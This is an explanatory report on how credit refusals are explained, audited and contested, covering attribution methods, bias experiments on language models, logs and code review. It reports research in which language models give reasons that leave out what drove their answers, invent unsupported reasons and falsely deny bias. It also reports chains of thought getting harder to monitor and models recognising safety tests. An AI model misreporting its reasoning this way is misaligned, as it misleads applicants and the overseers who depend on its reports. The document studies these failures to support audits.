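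Even a perfectly calculated attribution may not show how a model behaves. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behavior, such as whether a small change in a factor would raise or lower the prediction.

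Two models can give the same reason for a credit score even when acting on that reason would have opposite effects. Suppose each model estimates risk from card use alone. An applicant uses 82% of her card limit, and both models estimate her risk at 18%, compared with an average of 10%. Both give card use all 8 points of the difference because it is the only factor. She reads "high card use" and pays off a little of her balance, reducing her card use to 75%. One model might lower her estimated risk to 14%, while the other might raise it to 22% because the training software picked up a quirk in the data.

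Günther and colleagues reached a related result in a paper revised in November 2026. They call an explanation informative if it lets the reader rule out some model behaviour on other cases that the decision alone would not rule out. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree could treat any finite number of other people in any way and still give this applicant the same Shapley values. Collecting more explanations, however many, doesn't help.

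SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals become informative if the reader knows that the tree has a limited depth. A counterfactual is also informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because anyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is must then get the same decision as she did. But the software used in practice relies on shortcuts that don't guarantee this.

It is uncertain how much this matters for real credit models. The 300 trees in the loan example have eight end points each, so a programmer could rewrite them as a single tree with at most 2,100 tests on any path. Because the number of tests is limited, the negative result doesn't strictly apply. But a tree that deep can still do almost anything, and an explanation might rule out very little. The theory only establishes whether an explanation carries any information, and Günther and colleagues leave how much it carries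 to later research. They advise telling the reader something about how simple or stable the model is, along with the explanation.

### Whether an explanation can expose a wrong decision

An applicant who thinks the bank has made a mistake needs evidence that her own refusal was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the usual explanations can't provide this evidence, even if she has correct beliefs about how lending should work and notices that the explanation conflicts with them. The paper covers counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (a method that looks for a simple rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision).

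A counterfactual might show that a bank would have approved an applicant if she had used 81% of her card limit instead of 82%. She may rightly believe that two people this similar should get the same decision. One of the two decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the approval at 81%, in which case the bank was right to refuse her.

LIME gives the applicant even weaker grounds for challenging her refusal. Its formula might suggest that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which makes little sense. If the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the risk estimates for people like her must be wrong. But those errors may not affect any decisions. If the cut-off is 20%, someone whose risk is estimated at 25% would still be refused if the estimate were corrected to 30%. In general, an implausible formula of this kind shows only that the model makes an error for some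 applicants similar to her. Most models make some errors, so that isn't a good reason to overturn her refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues think a rejected applicant could use other evidence to contest the decision. She could prove that the bank used false information about her and that the model approves her with the correct information. She could also bring up a relevant fact the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job.

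Freiesleben and colleagues also suggest comparing the bank's model with alternatives that are just as good. Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, so the same data and procedure can yield many models with nearly the same accuracy. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it happened to use, there is at least a 40% chance that its decision was a mistake. A bank could calculate this for its own boosted trees, but it would need the vendor's help to do so for a vendor's model. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could be costly and might expose proprietary information.

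They also recommend that the bank show the applicant all the data it used about her. The woman with a stranger's late payment in her file could then find the mistake even if her letter gave the wrong reasons. But she would have hundreds of entries to check, so an accurate reason would save her a lot of time.

There is a little evidence about how experts respond to mistaken refusals. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) examined what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR. Participants saw explanations of two refused loans, one where the model had correctly judged the applicant to be high-risk and one where it had judged wrongly. The researchers saw no notable difference in the answers between the two cases. This fits the German result, but it is only a weak test of whether experts can detect errors, because the study was about their expectations.

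### When the bank's interests differ from the applicant's

Bordt and colleagues use several of these problems to argue against relying on post-hoc explanations in disputes. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a team looking for faults in its own model, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. Their standard example of an adversarial situation is a refused loan, where the applicant may want to show that the decision was unlawful and the bank would rather give her nothing she can use against it.

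An explanation is useful for challenging a decision only if it is true. But a complicated model usually has no single true explanation, as the 20 shared points in the two-factor model show. The bank chooses the method, its settings and the comparison group, and each choice can change the main reason given. The bank can therefore pick whichever reasonable explanation suits it, and an outsider can't show that the choice was wrong. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make these explanations misleading.

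Bordt and colleagues argue that having an independent examiner does not make post-hoc explanations useful in disputes. Even to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the decision, the examiner must be able to run cases through the model. With that access, she would learn more by testing the model directly, for instance by comparing how it treats men and women. They conclude that post-hoc explanations in disputes are either trivial or harmful, since a plausible one can make an arbitrary decision look justified. They think society should require models that people can read if it isn't willing to trust the firm with this much discretion.

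The argument against letting each bank decide how to explain its refusals is strong, but I see three reasons to think it goes too far. First, a bank's interests don't always oppose the applicant's. A bank loses money when it turns away someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason to want applicants to find mistakes in their files. Their interests are less aligned when the bank fears a discrimination claim.

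Some methods of explaining a credit score are better than others. In FinRegLab's tests, the tools differed greatly in how well they identified factors that mattered, although Bordt and colleagues say there is no objective reason to prefer one plausible explanation to another. A supervisor could rule out tools that do no better than chance, but the bank would still have some choice over which reasons to give, because even the best tools often identified different factors.

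Third, a regulator could require all lenders to use the same method and the same comparison group, much as accounting rules specify how firms value their assets. The method wouldn't have to be the only correct one. A bank could still influence the reasons through the way it built its model, but it could no longer try several explanations of a refusal and send the most convenient one. The CFPB's commentary instead accepts two comparison groups that can lead to different reasons.

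An applicant can't run cases through the bank's model the way an examiner can, and an examiner may never look at her file. The only explanation she gets may be a letter with imperfect reasons.

### What these methods do well

Shapley values are exact for models that add up a separate contribution from each factor, as a scorecard does, because there are no shared points to divide. In these models, a factor's Shapley value is its contribution to the applicant's score minus its average contribution in the comparison group. When the comparison group is all applicants, this is one of the two methods in the CFPB's commentary. The bank still has to choose the group, but that choice determines the values.

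For other models, explanations are more reliable when they group related factors. "Problems with mortgage payments" is a safer reason than "a mortgage payment 60 days late", because tools often agree on the broader reason even when they disagree on the specific one. However, a broader reason is less helpful to someone looking for a particular error.

Even critics of explanation methods accept that they are most useful for finding faults in models. Bordt and colleagues recommend them for debugging, and Günther and colleagues say that an occasional uninformative explanation does little harm there. The limits that make explanations weak evidence for an applicant matter much less to a validator, who doesn't need to prove that one refusal was wrong. If LIME suggests that larger loans improve people's chances, she can test for that fault by rerunning thousands of applications with different loan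 amounts, and she loses only an afternoon if it isn't there.

Explanation tools can also help a bank monitor a model over time. When Blattner and colleagues applied their models to data from a different period, some tools identified factors that accounted for a significant part of the change in the models' predictions and performance. A bank that sees its average risk estimates rise could use such a tool to check whether card use or late payments account for the increase.

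But finding the factor behind a problem doesn't always fix it. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a lender drops the factors that a tool identifies as the source of unequal results between groups. The resulting models were not significantly fairer, and they predicted defaults much less accurately. Software that automatically searched through many alternative models did better, and could offer the lender a range of compromises between fairness and accuracy. The earlier example of a bank that narrowed a racial gap by leaving out the type of shop was therefore optimistic. When hundreds of factors overlap, the remaining ones can often stand in for the few that the bank removes.

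## Do a language model's stated reasons describe its decision?

A bank that uses boosted trees needs a separate method to find the reasons for a refusal, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation itself, citing factors such as debt and late payments. Experiments since 2023 have found that these explanations often leave out things that changed the model's answer, and sometimes give reasons that nothing in the applicant's file supports.

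### How a model writes a decision and its reasons

Suppose the bank gives a language model the woman's loan application and asks for a recommendation followed by an explanation. As in the earlier example, "refuse" has a probability of 70% and "approve" 30%, and the random draw produces "refuse". The model then repeats its calculation on the text, which now includes "refuse", to choose the first word of the explanation, and does the same for each later word.

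If the draw had produced "approve", the model would have generated reasons for approval, perhaps including her three years in the same job. Her file and the model's weights would have been the same. The draw determined the outcome, but neither explanation would have included it.

The model therefore produces its explanation the same way it produces its decision. It has no record of which facts determined the decision, so it can't copy the explanation from one. The explanation may still be accurate, because later words can draw on numbers the model computed while processing the file. But training mostly rewards text that resembles what people write or approve of, so the model may cite debt and late payments simply because people who write about refused loans usually do.

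Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If such a model writes that an applicant's debts are too high and then recommends a refusal, the earlier sentence may well have affected the recommendation. This is an improvement on reasons added afterwards. But each word the model writes still depends on the applicant's whole file as well as the steps so far, so a fact in the file can affect the answer without appearing in any step.

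### Tests with planted hints

Nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so researchers test its explanations by giving it a reason to change its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

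Miles Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, the right answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). The models picked (A) more often on new questions, and biases of this sort cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and didn't mention the pattern.

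In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran similar tests on reasoning models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had driven their answers, and mentioned some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

Those models are now old, and reasoning models may already have been more faithful than their predecessors. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning. That study used only one kind of hint, a sign of which answer the user wanted, on one test of general knowledge. Other research that *Lie to Me* reviews found that faithfulness varies with both the task and the model. A bank therefore can't assume that a rate measured on quiz questions holds for loan files.

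A chain of thought can also mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites researchers who examined models' internal numbers and found that some models had settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning as if the question were still open. The paper itself studies cases where a hint appears in the chain of thought but not in the answer the user sees. A bank that saves only the final answer would have no record of the hint.

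The newest models may write down less of the reasoning behind their answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the written steps become weaker evidence of how they reached an answer, though neither result measures how often an explanation of a loan decision is false.

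### The mortgage experiment

When researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications, it replied that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*.

One study took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). Everything else, including income, debt and loan amount, stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval or refusal for each version and chose an interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and gave them rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The effect on approvals was about as large as taking 120 points off a white applicant's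 credit score.

The gap was wider for weaker applications. With a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to get approval than a white one, and her interest rate was about 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost her about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues also varied how the application signalled race and what instructions the model received:

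| Version of the test | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Race suggested by the applicant's name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| Race suggested by the city | Not statistically significant | 0.06 points |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None | 0.14 points |
| Race stated, with an instruction to obey fair lending law | Cut by about 70% | Cut by about 30% |

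The test with names is the most realistic, because an applicant's file often contains her name, but a lender wouldn't normally tell an underwriting model her race. The researchers don't expect banks to use general-purpose models for underwriting in this way. They chose mortgages partly because the rules are so strict that a model might have learned to follow them.

The researchers repeated the test, with each applicant's race stated, on eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all available by April 2024. Every model recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval gaps varied more, partly because Meta's Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of the Black applicants, compared with nearly all the white applicants. When it did answer, it recommended approval for Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often.

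The researchers told the models to reply with only two figures, so there were no explanations of individual decisions to check. However, the experiment disproves GPT-4 Turbo's general statement that it ignored personal characteristics. A bank would learn nothing about its lending by asking its vendor's model whether it discriminates and filing the answer as evidence.

### Whether newer tests find the same gap

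Later studies have reached different conclusions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models with published weights matched mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. They found no bias in the recommendations, but the models' internal computations still carried information about race.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), published in November, did find gaps. The researchers took 8,373 applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and showed each one to the models twice, once with the real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions.

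Three of the four models refused applications with the real neighbourhood significantly more often than the same applications with a white one. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the real neighbourhood and 34.0% with the white one. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate.

Instructions to be fair were much less reliable than in the earlier experiment. Llama's average gap of 12.0 points fell to 5.6 when it was told to ignore the neighbourhood's population, but rose to 14.1 when it was told to act as a fair lending examiner. Telling another model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act widened its gap from 4.1 points to 6.8.

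These figures may exaggerate the problem. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share but left out facts an underwriter would normally have, such as credit scores and savings, so the neighbourhood may have affected the decisions more than it would with a full file. The researchers also used a prompt format the models weren't trained on, which may have changed how the models responded to the instructions. All four models are small, with seven or eight billion weights. Neither study tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, so a bank that wants to use one would have to run the experiment itself.

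### Reasons that the file doesn't support

Agarwal and colleagues also asked the models to choose reasons for each refusal from the nine standard ones that US mortgage lenders report. The prompt contained no credit history, yet Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, often selected credit history as a reason. In Georgia, it did so in 52.6% of refusals when applications were paired with a Black neighbourhood, and in 45.9% when the same applications were paired with a white one.

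If the missing information was the problem, the model could have selected one of the list's separate reasons for incomplete applications or for information that the lender couldn't verify. An applicant who received the model's stated reason would look for a fault in her credit record, even though the model was never given that record.

The reasons were also unequal where the decisions looked fair. When Mistral refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other", which an applicant cannot correct or dispute, as a reason 51.3% of the time for the real version and 7.7% for the white one. The instructions to be fair tended to make this worse. Across 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group, Agarwal and colleagues found that the real version received "other" significantly more often in 20 without any instruction, and in 35 with the instruction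 to comply with the law.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared four small open models' descriptions of how factors affected their estimates with the measured effects. The models were given data on company bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. The researchers calculated Shapley values to see whether each factor tended to raise the model's estimate, lower it or do neither, then asked the model which of the three it expected. Depending on the model and the prompt, the answers matched the Shapley results for between 25% and 57% of the factors on average, compared with about 33% for guessing.

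In some cases a model said that a factor had a positive effect when higher values clearly lowered its estimates. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to the factors' names, such as those containing the word "profit". However, the questions were about each factor in general rather than a particular decision, and the models predicted the outcomes only slightly better than chance. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with loan data, but it adds little independent support because some of the researchers, methods and models were the same.

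Their method gives banks an alternative to asking the model for its reasons. With 21 factors, it requires about 440 runs of the model for each applicant, which is practical for a disputed refusal, though perhaps not for every application. The method works on data in columns, but an employer's letter about a gap in pay has no obvious set of factors to vary.

### When the model explains another system's decision

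A bank could let boosted trees make the decision and use a language model only to write the letter, but the language model would then be describing a calculation it did not perform. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested language models on this task and found that their rankings of the important factors generally matched the reference rankings poorly unless the researchers supplied those rankings. The bank should therefore calculate the reasons separately and give them to the language model to put into words.

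It also has to check the result. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audits letters of this kind against the figures behind them and warns that a fluent but unfounded explanation can persuade people more than a correct one.

Even a true reason may not help an applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A model correctly explained that the assets were above the limit. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

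Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations that 20 models gave for refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. An explanation passed the test if some change to the facts it mentioned would reverse the decision. In cases with several reasons for refusal, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason failed.

The best commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better, passing in 92% to 99% of cases. But most of the reasoning models tested fell below 80% when a case had four or more independent reasons. The weaker models did better when asked for every rule that applied. Another language model could spot the bad explanations when the researchers asked it whether acting on them would work, but it approved nearly all of them when asked only whether the reasons were correct.

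This makes a language model more useful for wording letters than for explaining its own decisions. When a decision follows fixed rules, a program can work out exactly which reasons apply and check the letter against those reasons.

### Why the same file can get different answers

Even if a bank removes the random draw by having the software always choose the most likely word, the output still varies somewhat because of how vendors run their models.

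A vendor's servers process requests from many customers together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. When the batch size changes, the software may add the same numbers in a different order. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a different total. If a computer keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can change the outcome when "approve" and "refuse" are almost equally likely.

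*LLM Output Drift* (2025), a paper about financial uses of language models, cites tests in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs even without random draws. It credits the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying batch size as the main cause of such variation in September 2025. The company also wrote software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. A bank that runs the model itself can use such software, but otherwise it depends on the vendor.

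The vendor may also change the model. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that a process that works well with one version may produce worse results after an unannounced update. It advises firms to request a specific version by its identifier and to repeat a standard set of tests after any change. A vendor could still change something without changing the identifier, and a bank can only try to detect this by testing.

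Suppose each run approves an applicant with probability 0.9. One run in ten then refuses her. The bank could instead run her file five times and follow the majority. She is approved if at least three runs approve her, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991

Of 1,000 such applicants, a single run would refuse about 100, while the majority vote would refuse about nine. Voting has less effect on close cases:

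| Chance that one run approves | Chance that a majority of five approves |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16.3% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

Voting can make decisions more consistent without making them more correct, as the last row shows. If the model misreads an applicant's bank statement in a way that makes nine runs in ten refuse her, voting raises her chance of a wrong refusal from 90% to 99.1%. All five runs use the same weights and the same file, so they tend to repeat the same mistakes. These figures apply only if the runs are independent draws. If every run always takes the most likely word, the five will usually agree, and voting won't change the result.

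Voting also leaves the bank with several explanations. If four runs refuse the applicant, two might cite late payments, one her card use and one her debts. The bank could put the most common reason in the letter, but counting the reasons the model wrote doesn't measure what affected the decision.

Some differences between a model's runs don't matter. In the actuarial paper, a model translated computer code ten times, and every version passed the tests even though the wording differed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that two models varied from run to run, but it measured only their wording, and the tasks weren't financial. It therefore doesn't show how often a model's recommendation would change, which is what matters to a bank.

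### What research on a model's internal workings can add

A researcher with inside access can study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Circuit tracing follows how some activations affect others as the model produces an answer, and shows the main influences in a diagram. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) applied this method to Claude's calculation of 36 + 59. Claude used two paths at once, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, Claude falsely said that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

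Tracing has been slow. At the time, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of only a few dozen words, and a loan file can contain thousands of words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activations into readable text. One copy of the model writes a description of a set of activations, another tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone, and training rewards both for a close match. In a safety test where Claude could destroy files, the descriptions suggested that Claude represented the situation as a test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this. On a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%.

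*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the descriptions can reveal traits a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. This is the most promising result for lending, because an examiner might discover that a model had inferred an applicant's sex from the application file. The examiner would still have to test whether that inference affected the recommendation. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, the models carried information about race internally, but their recommendations showed no racial bias.

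The descriptions are text from a language model, and they can be wrong. Anthropic has found some that mention details missing from the original text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. In one exercise, automated auditors had to find a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it.

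Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team was now prioritising work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That work includes monitors that inspect activations directly, which the team doesn't yet consider reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

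Regulators therefore shouldn't expect a complete account of a language model's decisions any time soon. A bank with only outside access to the model can't run these tools itself and would have to rely on the vendor.

### What a saved log proves

A bank can save the prompt, the model version, the settings and the output for every decision. The actuarial paper recommends recording the version and configuration alongside each output. If the log is complete and nobody has altered it, it settles some questions about a refusal but not others:

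| Question | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| What information did the model receive? | The full answer, if the log includes the bank's standing instructions and all attached documents |
| What did the model recommend, and what reasons did it write? | The exact text |
| Did the text misstate a fact in the file? | Enough to check, by comparing the two |
| Which model produced the output? | Only the version name that the vendor reported |
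| Did anyone rerun the file to get a different answer? | The other runs, if the software records every run automatically |
| Why did the model recommend a refusal? | The reasons it wrote, which may be false |

The bank should record every run, because staff could otherwise rerun the model until they get the answer they want. If each run has a 10% chance of approving an applicant, five runs have a 41% chance of producing at least one approval. A log that contained only that approval would look normal. The bank should also store a digital fingerprint of each entry where its lending staff can't change it, so that an auditor can tell whether anyone has edited the log.

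The log is most useful as a starting point for new tests. Suppose the woman complains about her refusal, and the bank reruns her saved prompt 100 times. If 30 runs approve her, chance played a large part in the refusal. The bank can then remove the stranger's late payment from her file and run it another 100 times. If 80 runs now approve her, the late payment affected the decision, whatever the model wrote in its explanation.

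These tests describe the original decision only if the bank can still use the same model version with the same settings. Vendors retire old versions, sometimes before a complaint reaches court. A bank that wants to defend its refusals should secure access to each version for as long as applicants can bring a claim, or run the tests before the vendor retires it.

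## What reading the source code shows and does not show

Since the stated reasons for a refusal can be wrong, an examiner might prefer to read the program behind the decision. Source code is the text that programmers write, and reading it can reveal faults that wouldn't appear in a refusal letter. But when a bank trains a model on past loans, much of what determines who gets credit is in the model's weights, which aren't part of the code.

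### Code and weights

In the loan example, the bank's programmers write code that prepares the data, for instance by dividing the applicant's debt payments by her income. Their code also sets the threshold at a 10% chance of default, applies fixed rules such as refusing anyone under 18, and tells the computer how to train the model. An examiner can read all of this code, but it does not contain the numbers in the 300 trees, which the computer produces when it runs the training program on the bank's data.

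A very small training program makes the difference clear. It lists past borrowers by how much of their card limit they used, tries a cut-off halfway between each pair of neighbours, and keeps the one that best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted. Two banks run the same program on four past borrowers each:

| | Past borrowers' card use | Cut-off chosen | Applicant who uses 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
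| Bank A | 40%, 60% and 84% repaid; 96% defaulted | 90% | Approved |
| Bank B | 40% and 60% repaid; 76% and 96% defaulted | 68% | Refused |

An examiner who compared the two banks' code would find no difference. To learn which applicants either bank refuses, she would need the cut-off, which is this model's only weight, or the data that produced it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that in machine learning generally, the code shows the learning method but not the rule that the computer derived from the data.

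If a committee chose a scorecard's points and a programmer typed them in, the code, or a settings file beside it, contains the whole rule.

### What a reviewer can find

Code review works best for finding problems that someone wrote into the code by hand. A reviewer can search the if-then statements for one that refuses all applicants from a certain town, and check the list of inputs for a forbidden one, such as religion.

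Some inputs are lawful but shouldn't be in the training data. Suppose the bank's records include the number of calls each borrower received from the debt collection department. A model trained on that number would do very well in tests on old loans, because mostly borrowers in trouble get such calls. It would do badly on new applicants, who haven't had any. Programmers call this a leak, because the training data includes information that wouldn't be available when the bank decides on a loan.

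Errors in handling data can do as much harm. If a credit bureau writes 99 when it has no record of late payments, and the bank's program treats this as 99 late payments, people with no borrowing history will look like the worst risks.

A reviewer can also compare the code with the documents that describe it. She might find, for example, that the bank's policy sets the pass mark at 110 while the program uses 115. But she has to know that she is reading the version the bank runs. Kroll and colleagues add that most programs depend on other software, and that a different version of one component can change what the same line of code does. So she needs details of the whole system, not just the bank's own files.

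Even careful reviewers miss errors in source code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that much of the internet relied on, came from a common programming error. Anyone could read the code, and experts had, but the flaw went unnoticed for two years until 2014. Commercial tools designed to catch that type of error also missed it. Automated review has improved a great deal since then, but a tool can't detect that a pass mark of 115 is wrong without the bank's policy.

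### The Earnest settlement

A real case gives some idea of how much code review would catch. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest Operations over its use of AI in lending. The settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations, which Earnest denies.

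| Allegation | What the code would probably show |
|---|---|
| Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who weren't citizens and had no green card | The whole rule |
| Until September 2017, its refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones | The input and its weight, but not the effect on each group |
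| Earnest didn't test its models for disparate impact | Very little, since staff could run such tests separately |
| Until 2018, underwriters could override the model at their own discretion, although written policy required approval from a senior credit officer or committee | At most, that the software allowed overrides |
| Staff gave applicants inaccurate reasons because the real ones weren't on a menu | The gaps in the menu, but not what staff did about them |

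A code reviewer can easily find a fault like the immigration rule. Earnest applied the rule before assessing whether the applicant could repay, so a reviewer wouldn't have needed to understand the model to find it.

The college default rate is a harder case. People had chosen the refinancing model's factors and weights by hand, so a reviewer could have seen exactly how much the college counted, but would have needed data on the applicants to learn that this hurt some groups more than others. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions. A model that learns from past decisions can pick up a penalty that nobody wrote into the code, so its training code could look harmless.

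The inaccurate reasons came partly from the code. Programmers had built a fixed list of reasons into a drop-down menu, and some versions left out education factors that the models used, such as school rank and degree type. Comparing the models' inputs with the menu would have exposed the gap. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes didn't produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the application had failed, without any insight into the scoring model's decision.

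Other allegations concerned what people did. Internal messages showed underwriters discussing one another's biases, and Earnest had no set practice for recording why underwriters departed from the model. Earnest required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but the compliance officer never received any.

The remedies go well beyond code. At least once a year, Earnest must list each lending model's training algorithm, training and test data, parameters (weights), dates of use and fairness test results. For every application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. It must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending and to check every reason in every refusal letter. An examiner could use these records to reconstruct an old decision, which she couldn't do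 from the source code alone.

Part of the state's case relied on disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a theory that federal credit rules stopped recognising in July 2026. But Massachusetts made its allegations under its own consumer protection law, so a similar case might still succeed there.

### What no checking tool can do

No tool can read every possible lending program and correctly determine whether the program ever treats two applicants differently because of their religion. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

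The proof shows that such a tool would solve a problem already known to be impossible to solve. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a lending program ever refuses anyone. For any other program, X, we could write a lending program that runs X and then refuses the applicant. If X runs forever, the lending program never reaches the refusal, so the tool's answer would reveal whether X ever finishes.

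Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. If one could, a programmer could write a program that uses the procedure to predict whether the program itself will finish and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

The theorem is about all possible programs, including those that run forever or accept unlimited inputs, so it matters less for a bank's model. A model with fixed weights performs a limited number of calculations and stops, and an application form allows a limited number of different answers, so a computer could in principle try them all.

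Checking every possible applicant is easy for a scorecard with four factors of six levels each, because there are only 1,296. A model with ten factors, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ possible applicants, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about three million years. For a language model that reads 1,000 words, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits.

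A validator can sometimes use the weights to prove something about every possible applicant without testing each one. Suppose she wants to prove that an extra late payment never lowers anyone's estimated risk. She can check the 300 trees one at a time, because each has only eight end points. If an extra late payment never lowers the result of any tree, it can't lower the total for any applicant. If one tree fails, the check is inconclusive, since the other trees may outweigh it. Kroll and colleagues recommend designing programs from the start so that people can prove such properties. No comparable shortcut is known for a language model with billions of weights.

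### Whether disclosure is necessary or sufficient

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. They point out that an applicant who sees a published rule still can't tell whether the bank applied it to her. Publishing the rule can also make it less useful. If people know that card use counts, they can pay down their balances just before applying and borrow again afterwards, without becoming safer borrowers.

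They argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography can prove some things about a secret rule. To make a cryptographic commitment, the bank calculates a short string of characters from its model and publishes it before any applications arrive. Nobody can work out the model from the string, but if the bank later switches models, the new one won't match the string. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the bank show that the committed model produced an applicant's result from her data, without revealing the model.

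These methods show that the bank applied the same rule, fixed in advance, to everybody. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and they acknowledge that the rule could still be bad. Earnest's immigration rule could have passed this check if the company applied it to everyone. The methods can also prove that a model ignores a particular fact, such as race, but the model can still use other facts that correlate with race. And because the bank or vendor has to build these tools into the system, they don't help much with a finished product that lacks them.

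Examiners still have reason to read code. Kroll and colleagues say that reading it can make testing more efficient. If the code treats all incomes above $50,000 alike, a tester needs to try only one of them. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) also rejects the idea that software is inherently impossible to understand. On this view, a bank that uses a model nobody can understand has chosen to do so and should be accountable for that choice.

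### What open weights add

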